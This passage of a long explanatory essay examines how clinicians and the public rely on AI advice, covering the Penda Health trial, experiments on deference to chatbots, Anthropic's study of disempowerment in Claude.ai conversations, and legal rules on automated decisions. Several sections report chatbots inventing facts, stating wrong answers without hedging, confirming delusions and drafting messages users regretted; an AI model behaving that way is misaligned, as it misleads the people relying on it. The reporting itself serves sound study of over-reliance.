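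Abaluck and colleagues also measured how well the workers selected advice. The model gave an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and those about tests and drugs were about as likely to move the worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Workers followed about a third of all recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. They had been told in training that the advice might be wrong and that they should adopt only what they agreed with. Like Carla, who chose her overrides at random, they had little ability to tell which advice to reject, even though they were free to reject it.

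These workers have a narrower role than Kenya's clinical officers and said they would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician. The results may not apply to Penda, but they are relevant to understaffed public clinics where such workers are the main providers.

Rwanda appears to have no comparable published trial. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Kenyan study, describes a Rwandan test on written cases. The study reports that in this test language models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than local clinicians on a five-point scale, and that the models scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower when working in Kinyarwanda. Written cases already contain the findings that a health worker would have to obtain from a patient, so the test does not measure the difficulty of obtaining them, which limited the tool in Kano.

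### When deferring makes sense

If the trial panel's ratings are right, a clinical officer who followed all 1,000 red warnings would accept 918 good ones and 42 bad ones. For an officer who cannot tell the two apart and has nobody to ask, ignoring every warning would be better than following every warning only if a bad one did about 22 times as much harm as a good one prevented. Following every warning in that situation would not count as over-reliance in the strict sense.

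This argument depends on the quality of the advice where the officer works. In Kano, where recommendations about tests and drugs were about as likely to hurt as to help, following all of them would have achieved little. The argument is also stronger for a single piece of advice than for a whole system. A Penda clinic handles about 25,000 visits a year. If 35% of them produced one red warning each, the clinic would receive about 22 good warnings and one bad one every day. An officer who sees a few of these warnings may reasonably follow them all, but her employer has enough cases to find the pattern in the bad ones and correct it.

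Officers also often have options between following the advice and ignoring it. An officer who cannot judge whether a drug is safe can call a physician, refer the patient or choose a course that is easy to reverse. Following a mistaken warning to measure a child's oxygen does little harm. Wrongly withholding an antibiotic may do much more, so a recommendation to withhold one deserves a second opinion where available.

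### Horizon1000

In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, a programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa and their surrounding communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda. OpenAI says the two organisations are committing $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, while GeekWire reports "up to" that amount. The tools will help with patient intake, triage, follow-up, referrals and medical information in local languages. AI Consult has a narrower range of tasks, and the evidence from Penda does not cover everything Horizon1000 plans to do.

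The programme responds to a severe staff shortage. Healthcare Digital's *Why Bill Gates & OpenAI Invest in AI Healthcare in Africa* quotes OpenAI's figure of a shortfall of about 5.6 million health workers in sub-Saharan Africa. Foreign support has also shrunk. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, points out that the announcement came about a year after the Trump administration shut down the American aid agency USAID.

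GeekWire reports that the organisations want to augment health workers, not replace them. But Health Policy Watch's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026) quotes the goal of making care "much higher quality, and if possible, twice as efficient". Less paperwork could provide some of that efficiency. But if it means twice as many patients per worker, the median consultation in the Kenyan trial would shrink from 11 minutes to five and a half, leaving less time to check advice. In the 2025 study, clinicians with AI Consult spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. The extra time was concentrated in visits with many signals, where they also avoided more treatment errors.

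Spread evenly, $50 million comes to $50,000 per clinic, including the technology and support that the partners supply in kind. The language model cost only about four cents per patient in the trial, or $1,000 a year for a clinic as busy as Penda's. Most of the money could therefore go to computers, connections, training and supervision, but $50,000 over two or three years will not buy much of all four.

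Penda had an unusual advantage in supervision. It had used electronic records since 2017, and an earlier set of automatic reminders had helped raise adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Its managers could see more than 8,000 of the model's responses a day, watch clinicians at work and coach those who ignored warnings. Even so, the warnings initially made little difference. A clinic without such managers may get less benefit from the same software, and has fewer people to notice when the advice is wrong. But its staff may also make more errors that the tool could correct, so the benefit could be larger if they use it well.

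Little has been published about how Horizon1000 will monitor the advice. Its main target, the number of clinics, measures how far the tools have spread, not whether patients do better. Outside regulators may not monitor the advice either. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, according to Agweyu and colleagues' trial report. To detect over-reliance, the programme would need to record what the tool advised and what the health worker did, and have physicians re-examine a random sample of patients, as in Kano.

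### Outages and new models

Robert Korom of Penda told TIME that the results had "shifted what we expect as standard of care" and that Penda probably wouldn't want its clinicians "to be completely without this". That is a reasonable response to a tool that seems to reduce errors, but relying on the tool makes an outage more serious. AI Consult needs a connection to the online record system and to OpenAI's model. During the first weeks of the 2025 rollout, simultaneous requests slowed it so much that advice arrived too late to be useful.

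An outage is most dangerous if the clinician mistakes the absence of a warning for approval. Penda added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear, and it also shows that the check has run. If no tick appears, the clinician knows the tool isn't checking her work, but she still needs to be in the habit of checking it herself.

*Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* describes a tool for newborn care that health workers used for 550 babies at four rural Kenyan facilities. Connections are less reliable in rural areas, and the tool's developers designed it to keep working offline. They also combined it with human coaching. Independent experts rated 75% of its recommendations as correct and 15% as partly correct. Staff or their coaches have to catch the other 10% or so, but the tool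 may continue to give advice when a health worker cannot reach a coach.

Changing the model can disrupt clinicians' checking even when the new model is better on average. Penda designed AI Consult so that it could replace GPT-4o with another model, but the instructions that define a red warning may produce different results with the new one. Suppose the old model catches nine out of ten unsafe prescriptions in pregnancy, and clinicians rely on it to do so. If the new model catches only seven but finds many more infections, total errors may fall while pregnant women face more risk. Clinicians would have no reason to check these prescriptions more carefully unless someone told them about the difference.

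Penda can already test for this by running a model and recording its warnings without showing them. At the trial's price, running a new model beside the old one for a month would cost a clinic with 2,000 visits about $80. Paying physicians to review the cases in which the two models disagree would cost more.

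## Chatbots as advisers to the public

At Penda Health, managers can see which warnings a clinical officer ignores, and physicians can review her cases. Nobody does this for people who ask a chatbot whether a rash is dangerous, whether they can ignore an eviction notice, or whether to cash in a pension. They make the decision themselves, with no colleague to consult and no appeal procedure if it goes wrong. Nobody records whether they followed the advice, so there is no acceptance rate to examine.

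Many people use large language model chatbots as advisers. In January 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health, and that about seven in ten health conversations took place outside normal clinic hours. It also counted between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many users could have seen a doctor or afforded other advice.

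### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People can avoid acting on bad advice by admitting that they don't know enough, and then waiting or asking someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to a language model makes people less willing to do this. In five online experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also get an answer from the model Step 3.5 Flash, though they never saw its name.

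In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions and people with AI declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers. This time, people without AI declined 44% and people with AI declined 3%. In the next three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

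| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (AI answer always shown) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
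| 4 (AI answer always shown) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups in the last three experiments, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Extra guesses cannot explain this drop, because replacing an "I don't know" with a wrong guess does not change the number of right answers. So on at least 18 of every 100 questions, people with AI gave a wrong answer where they would otherwise have been right. They were also much more confident with AI, and in the second experiment the unpaid participants rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100 with it and 29.6 without it.

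The researchers picked these questions because the model got them wrong. Small visual details rarely appear in online text, so language models tend to invent them, and Step 3.5 Flash was wrong almost every time. The 9.2% therefore measures how much people defer to a wrong answer, not how accurate they would be with a chatbot on ordinary questions. The researchers also checked three newer models, which failed on the hardest question but were often right on the other five.

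Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, since the tool was unreliable. But the participants did not know it was unreliable, and a person whose chatbot usually gets film questions right could reasonably expect it to be right again. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when the advice is usually correct. If people do, that could be an advantage, because they would give more right answers.

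The payments allow a rough estimate of what deferring to the AI cost. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is better than even. On the reported averages, people without AI would have lost between 3 and 8 cents over the six questions, and people with AI between 36 and 39 cents. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing. Payment made people more careful. In the second experiment, they consulted the AI on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and in all three experiments their accuracy with AI rose by between five and seven percentage points. They still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

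Outside the laboratory, a wrong answer often costs more than a right one gains. If acting on right advice brings a benefit *G* and acting on wrong advice does harm *L*, then acting is worthwhile only if the chance that the advice is right exceeds

*L* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose that wrong advice to change the dose of a medicine would do nine times as much harm as right advice would do good. The patient should then be at least 90% sure that the advice is right before following it. This assumes that doing nothing is harmless, as in the film experiments. A tenant who has an imminent court hearing and cannot afford a lawyer may lose his home if he does nothing, so it can be reasonable for him to act on advice he trusts much less.

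### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from giving a tool a defined task, as people do with a calculator. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants attempted seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

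Participants with AI could consult GPT-4o as often as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one for each puzzle, chosen at random, with a short explanation. The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with AI solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

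The 79.8% figure overstates the AI's influence, because some of the people who "followed" its wrong advice would have given the same answer alone. The AI's wrong answer was always the one people are inclined to give anyway, and people without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong. A better measure is the fall in accuracy from 45.8% without AI to 31.5% when the AI was wrong, about 14 percentage points. People consulted the AI on only 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong, so if their other answers were unaffected, the fall on the puzzles where they consulted it would be about 27 points.

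Despite this, participants using the AI were more accurate on average (roughly 51%) than people working alone (45.8%), because the AI was right about half the time. At the same rates of use, they would have benefited from any AI that was right more than about 36% of the time. People who are bad at a task can gain from advice that is often wrong, even if they rarely spot the errors.

Participants with AI rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, and their confidence did not clearly fall as they received more wrong answers. In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy, but there was no reliable sign that it made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. In the third, payment and immediate feedback on each answer reduced deference to the AI but did not eliminate it. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong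 advice in the first two experiments. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were better at resisting wrong advice in the first experiment, but in the second there was no link between test scores and following the AI.

### A capable model whose users did no better

Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to decide what to tell it, whereas in the film experiments one click sent the question to the model. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well the public does this in a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some participants could use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while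 a control group could use any source they liked.

When the researchers gave the models the situations directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group.

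Over-reliance cannot explain this result, because participants would have done far better by copying the models' answers to the full descriptions, had they been able to obtain them. Participants often left out symptoms, and sometimes they did not choose a relevant condition that a chatbot had named. Because of the missing symptoms, the models had less information than when the researchers tested them alone, so participants were not simply failing to use advice that was 95% accurate. The model in Kano also lacked information when health workers had not asked about a symptom.

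The participants did not have the symptoms they described, and people who are ill may give fuller answers or may be too frightened to. The models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but higher scores on medical exams would not show that they do.

In the film experiments people followed the AI too readily, whereas in the Oxford study they often failed to use the information it had. The type of answer may explain some of the difference. A film question has one short answer, which is easy to adopt. A conversation about symptoms may produce several possible conditions and some general advice, and an untrained user has to choose among them.

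### Direct answers and later reliance

Members of the public may ask a chatbot for advice every day, so the effects of repeated use matter as well as the response to a single answer. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared three chatbots: one gave people instructions for doing a task, one gave the answer and one gave both. In a summary of his research, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola reports that direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The summary does not give the size of the effect.

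*Your brain on AI*, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Lab, similarly reports that people who had used AI became 15% worse at identifying fake news without it than they had been before, although about a quarter felt that they had improved. *Consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, from MIT News, reports that people later did better without help if the AI had asked them guiding questions or gently challenged them when they were going wrong, though both methods could slow them down at first.

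People may also give up more easily once the AI is gone. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* describes an experiment in which some participants had AI help with fraction problems. They solved nearly all the problems while the AI was available. On the last three, without it, they got fewer right than a control group and skipped almost twice as many. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers took skipping as a sign that people had stopped trying. The film experiments measured something different, because the AI remained available and people declined almost nothing.

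These experiments can show that a habit forms quickly, but a few minutes of worse performance isn't lasting skill loss. If someone's judgement did decline over months of asking a chatbot at home, nobody could tell, because there would be no unaided results to compare.

### Delegated judgement in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of dependence in 1.5 million conversations held on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude.ai is the consumer chatbot of Anthropic, the AI company where both lead authors work. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used language models to read the conversations. One model discarded those with no relevant content, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a person ends up with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that do not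 reflect their own values. It rated the risk in each of these three categories as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Category | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusions or invents information |
| Delegated value judgements | The user regularly asks the AI to judge right and wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI |
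| Delegated actions | The user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

Severe cases were rare. The most common category, distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two categories each occurred in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations. With moderate cases included, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a rating in at least one category, compared with about 5% for health and wellness and below 1% for software development. Even a low rate can involve many people, since ChatGPT alone has more than 800 million weekly users. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if the Claude rate applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential for distorted beliefs.

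A high rating does not mean that anything bad happened, so the researchers also looked for signs in the conversation that the user had adopted a false belief or regretted an action. They found signs of false beliefs in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations (about 720) and signs of regretted actions in 0.018% (about 270). Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that the AI had drafted, and wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me".

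These figures leave out most of what happens after people receive advice. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so a man who missed a court deadline because of a wrong answer, and never mentioned it to Claude, would not be counted as harmed. The categories also give most weight to decisions that involve a person's values. If a woman asks whether two medicines are safe together and follows a wrong reply, she has not delegated a moral judgement, and her case would count as a distorted belief only if the rating model detected the mistake.

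The rates are also imprecise. More than 95% of the rating model's judgements were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a conversation rated severe could still be one that a human would rate moderate. Errors matter more when the outcome is rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up 0.05% of all conversations, which is most of the reported 0.076%.

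To study change over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the topics where such conversations were most common, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase.

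This rise does not establish that people became more dependent. Users who rate conversations are not typical of all users, and who rates them may have changed. For example, as models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users have a reason to complain, and personal conversations become a larger share of those rated. People may also have become more willing to tell a chatbot about their troubles. The rise came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to either model. Following the same people for a year would give a clearer answer.

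Some users have few alternatives to a chatbot. The researchers also looked at conversations in which people seemed to need the AI to function in daily life. In about a quarter of the moderate and severe cases, other support was missing or had broken down, or the user rejected it. Advice to talk to a friend or a professional may be correct but of little use to these people.

### Verdicts, reasons and evidence

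The form of a chatbot's reply can affect how much a person relies on it. A man might ask whether he should accept $5,000 from his former employer to drop a claim for unpaid wages. The chatbot can tell him to accept, or it can set out what the decision depends on, such as the strength of his evidence and how long he can manage without the money. It can also state how certain it is, show him the relevant law or ask what matters most to him.

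Users may not reward a chatbot for leaving the decision to them. In Anthropic's data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had come to believe something false. The share was below average when users showed signs of regretting their actions. A company that trained a model on such ratings could end up encouraging replies that mislead people without their noticing.

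Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. The model they used had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a chatbot to take over a judgement, generated 32 replies to each and used the model to choose among them. The chosen replies took over the user's judgement about as often as the others did, so the model neither encouraged nor prevented the behaviour on these artificial prompts.

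Explaining a verdict often does less to prevent over-reliance than one might expect. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a 2021 study by the University of Washington and Microsoft in which explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct. Spatola cites a Stanford University analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation is easier than doing the task and the user has a reason to check. If the man with the wage claim cannot assess a legal argument, it may just make the verdict sound better supported.

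Stating uncertainty has better support. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite earlier research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" reduced over-reliance. But the warning has to appear when the answer is doubtful. In one reply in the film experiments, Step 3.5 Flash stated without a hedge that a character drove a 2007 Fiat 500, when the car was actually a 2008 Toyota.

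People may also disregard an AI's stated confidence when it is justified. In an experiment described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than the AI would have done alone, and they sometimes overrode it even when it was 95% confident. Having the AI hedge more often would not fix this under-reliance.

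Warren and colleagues asked 208 online participants to review an AI's verdicts on eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw how certain the AI was and could open two documents it had based its verdict on. Depending on their group, they also saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or neither. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

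Most participants named the documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when the AI gave an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. Participants who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations, so they may be the least likely to check its answers even though they have the greatest need to. Every group could open the documents, so the experiment does not show how much worse people would have done without them.

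It also made checking unusually easy. The documents were on the same page as the verdict, and participants had up to five minutes for each claim. The researchers had added the time limit and changed the question after people in a small trial run concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. Chatbots more often link to their sources. Warren and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who saw sources relied less on wrong answers but opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Seeing the name of a reputable source may have influenced them more than reading it. Citations could even make wrong advice more convincing to doctors, as in the CORA study.

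Asking for the user's own view first and asking guiding questions both take time, and the first has had mixed results among doctors. Speed is one reason people use these tools. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found that people completed tasks more quickly with search based on a language model than with ordinary search. A chatbot should tell a parent whose child has swallowed cleaning fluid to call the emergency services, without first asking for the parent's opinion. Sharma and colleagues make a similar exception for people in acute crisis, arguing that safety should come before protecting their independence.

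Asking the user for facts, such as when a headache started and whether the neck is stiff, could improve the chatbot's answer by supplying details that participants in the Oxford trial left out. Asking her what she thinks is wrong may help her judgement later, but it delays the answer, and some people will give up before they get it.

Whether guiding questions work better than a plain answer could depend on how many people give up before the end. Suppose, as an invented example, that a plain answer leads 90% of people to the right action. A series of guiding questions leads 96% of those who finish to the right action, but only 50% of those who give up. If 5% give up, 93.7% of all users act rightly, which is better than with the plain answer. If 20% give up, the figure falls to 86.8%. The two methods do equally well when about 13% give up. People who are ill, frightened or reading in a second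 language may be more likely to stop early, so a format that improves the average result could still make things worse for them.

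## When the law treats advice as a decision

Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice has made the decision herself, so she has no one else's decision to contest. If a bank, employer or hospital uses a tool to decide about her, she may have legal rights, but these can depend on whether the tool made the decision or merely supported it. European data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. American law treats much medical software as a medical device, which its makers may need clearance to sell. A tool that only advises can fall outside either set of rules, so its makers and users have a reason to call it decision support.

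Courts and regulators have distinguished advice from decisions either by whether a person could reject the advice or by what people actually do with it. If someone signs every recommendation without reading it, the system's output would count as advice under the first test but as a decision under the second.

### The SCHUFA judgment

In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA's score is a statistical forecast of whether someone will repay, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made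 the decisions.

The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

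The CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023) sets out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, automated processing alone must produce it, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The court held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA's score also met the second condition, because software produced it. For the third, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Calculating the score was therefore itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it.

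A loan officer's involvement does not affect the second condition, because the court looked at how SCHUFA produced the score, not at how the bank handled the application. The officer's conduct does matter to the third condition, because the score would have less effect on applicants if loan officers often lent to people with low scores.

The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. The bank generally does not know how the agency calculates scores, so it could not explain the score either. Treating the score as a "preparatory act" would let companies get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply now falls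 on the credit agency as well as the lender.

The judgment left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorises SCHUFA's scoring. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulates how scores are used but not how they are calculated. The judgment did not ban credit scores or give OQ her loan.

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on a related case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment used their data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

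In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then automate a decision that a contract requires even if a person could have made it. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the change. The article would still apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so courts would still have to decide which decisions meet that description.

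### A lender that follows 95% of scores

Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 applications, 200 of them from people with low scores. Each lender follows the score in 950 cases, an acceptance rate of 95%, and overrides it in the other 50. Lender A uses all its overrides to approve applicants with low scores, while Lender B uses all of its to reject applicants with good scores.

| | Low scores refused | Good scores approved | Acceptance rate | Share of low scores that led to refusal |
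|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 150 of 200 | 800 of 800 | 95% | 75% |
| Lender B | 200 of 200 | 750 of 800 | 95% | 100% |

The finding in SCHUFA concerned what happens to people with low scores, so the last column matters more than the acceptance rate. Lender B's practice easily fits the judgment. Lender A's is doubtful because, although the CJEU did not set a threshold, three refusals in four is probably not "almost all", even if the score strongly influenced each refusal.

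The court also did not say whether the test is how often the lender agrees with the score or how much the score influences the lender. "In almost all cases" describes frequency, while "draws strongly" and "determining role" describe influence. An officer who studies each applicant's income and debts may refuse the same people as one who reads only the score. The court did not have to choose between the two tests because it accepted the Wiesbaden court's account of what banks do. Its conclusion rests on that factual finding, a point emphasized on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023). A bank with evidence of real checks could argue in another court that its own practice is different.

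The credit agency's position is also unclear if both lenders buy the same score. The score could count as a decision about Lender B's applicants but not about Lender A's, and the agency may not know how either lender uses it.

The judgment's reasoning is harder to apply when one organisation both calculates the score and acts on it, as Polish job centres did. A job centre cannot claim that another body knows how the profile was calculated. The dispute would instead be about whether a five-minute interview and a counsellor's signature were enough to stop the decision from being solely automated, which the Polish Constitutional Court did not decide. The judgment also does not settle the status of VioGén, whose acceptance rate is also about 95%, because separate EU rules cover data that the police use to prevent crime.

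### The American exemption for clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In December 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support tools in a law called the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which gives the agency's non-binding interpretation of the exemption, lists four criteria. The software must meet all of them:

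- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or published studies.
- It supports a health professional or gives her recommendations.
- It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

The first criterion excludes image-recognition tools that mark mammograms or colonoscopy video. The third excludes software that advises patients directly, although other FDA policies may still exempt such software from enforcement.

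For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker state which patient data the software uses and describe in plain language how it works, what data its developers used and how well it performed in tests. The software should also alert the professional to missing or unexpected data. In one of the FDA's examples, a program ranks treatments for depression by comparing the patient's record with a database of clinical studies. Although the doctor has time to assess the studies and can see which of the patient's data the program used, the program fails the criterion because it does not give her the full studies or show which of them best match her patient.

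Tools for urgent decisions also fail the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. A program that searches records for signs of sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when action is urgent. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, objects that the agency cites only a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference to support this claim. Newer experiments give the claim mixed support. Pathologists with a time limit gave an AI's estimates more weight but did not abandon correct answers more often. These results do not affect the FDA's first point, that professionals need time to check the advice.

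The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that the agency made the revisions without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The commissioner, Martin Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

| | Guidance of 2022 | Guidance of January 2026 |
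|---|---|---|
| One recommendation instead of several | Did not qualify | FDA will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk scores | Did not qualify | Allowed in some cases, such as a long-term risk of heart disease, but not a risk within the next 24 hours |
| Urgent decisions | Excluded under the third criterion | Excluded under the fourth |

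According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the last change leaves the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions as it was. The first change, which concerns software that gives a single recommendation, is more important. Cooley writes that such software can now count as exempt, but the guidance is narrower than that. Software that gives a specific output still fails the third criterion, and the FDA says only that it does not intend to enforce the rules. The agency could withdraw that policy without any change in the law.

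A single recommendation may also be easier to defer to, because the doctor only has to agree with it instead of choosing from, say, four antibiotics. In its examples, the FDA assumes that the doctor will review the output before acting on it.

### What a user could do and what users do

The fourth criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to let the professional do. In the FDA's examples of exempt software, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the evidence. The maker does not have to show that anyone opens the studies. A program has the same legal status in a clinic that allows 30 minutes for each patient as in one that allows six. The FDA says only that developers may need to test the software with users "in some cases". The information the FDA recommends providing could even make wrong advice more persuasive, as citations may have done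 in the CORA study.

Product regulators still have good reasons to use this kind of test. They often have to classify software before anyone uses it, and the maker controls what appears on the screen but not how many patients a hospital schedules each morning. The test can show that a careful doctor would be able to check the advice. Someone else then has to find out whether the hospital gives her enough time to do so. State laws that require a doctor to review each insurance denial are aimed more at this second problem.

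Under SCHUFA, the test is instead how lenders use the score in practice, so a credit agency could comply with the law one year and break it the next because those lenders had become less careful. The agency would need to monitor them, and they may not want to share their records.

### Preparatory tasks under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes a similar distinction. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve certain purposes in areas such as employment, credit, policing and migration, and their makers must meet extra requirements. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify by performing only a "preparatory task" for an assessment that a person will make.

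The exemption for preparatory work never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates or predicts things about them from their personal data. It therefore doesn't cover credit scores or predictions of whether someone will find work, even though it resembles the argument that SCHUFA lost. It is meant for tasks such as translating or indexing documents.

Summaries are harder to classify. Suppose a language model condenses a 60-page file into one page for a caseworker who has six minutes. The summary contains no score or recommendation, so the system's maker might call the task preparatory. If the summary omits a letter that would have changed the caseworker's mind, it has influenced the decision as much as a wrong score would. The exemption should not apply then, but the maker is the first to assess whether it does, before anyone has used the system.

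Article 14 requires systems that remain high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the output and to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. These requirements mostly concern what overseers can do rather than what they actually do. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since general warnings did little to stop clinicians from following wrong advice. Article 26 also requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

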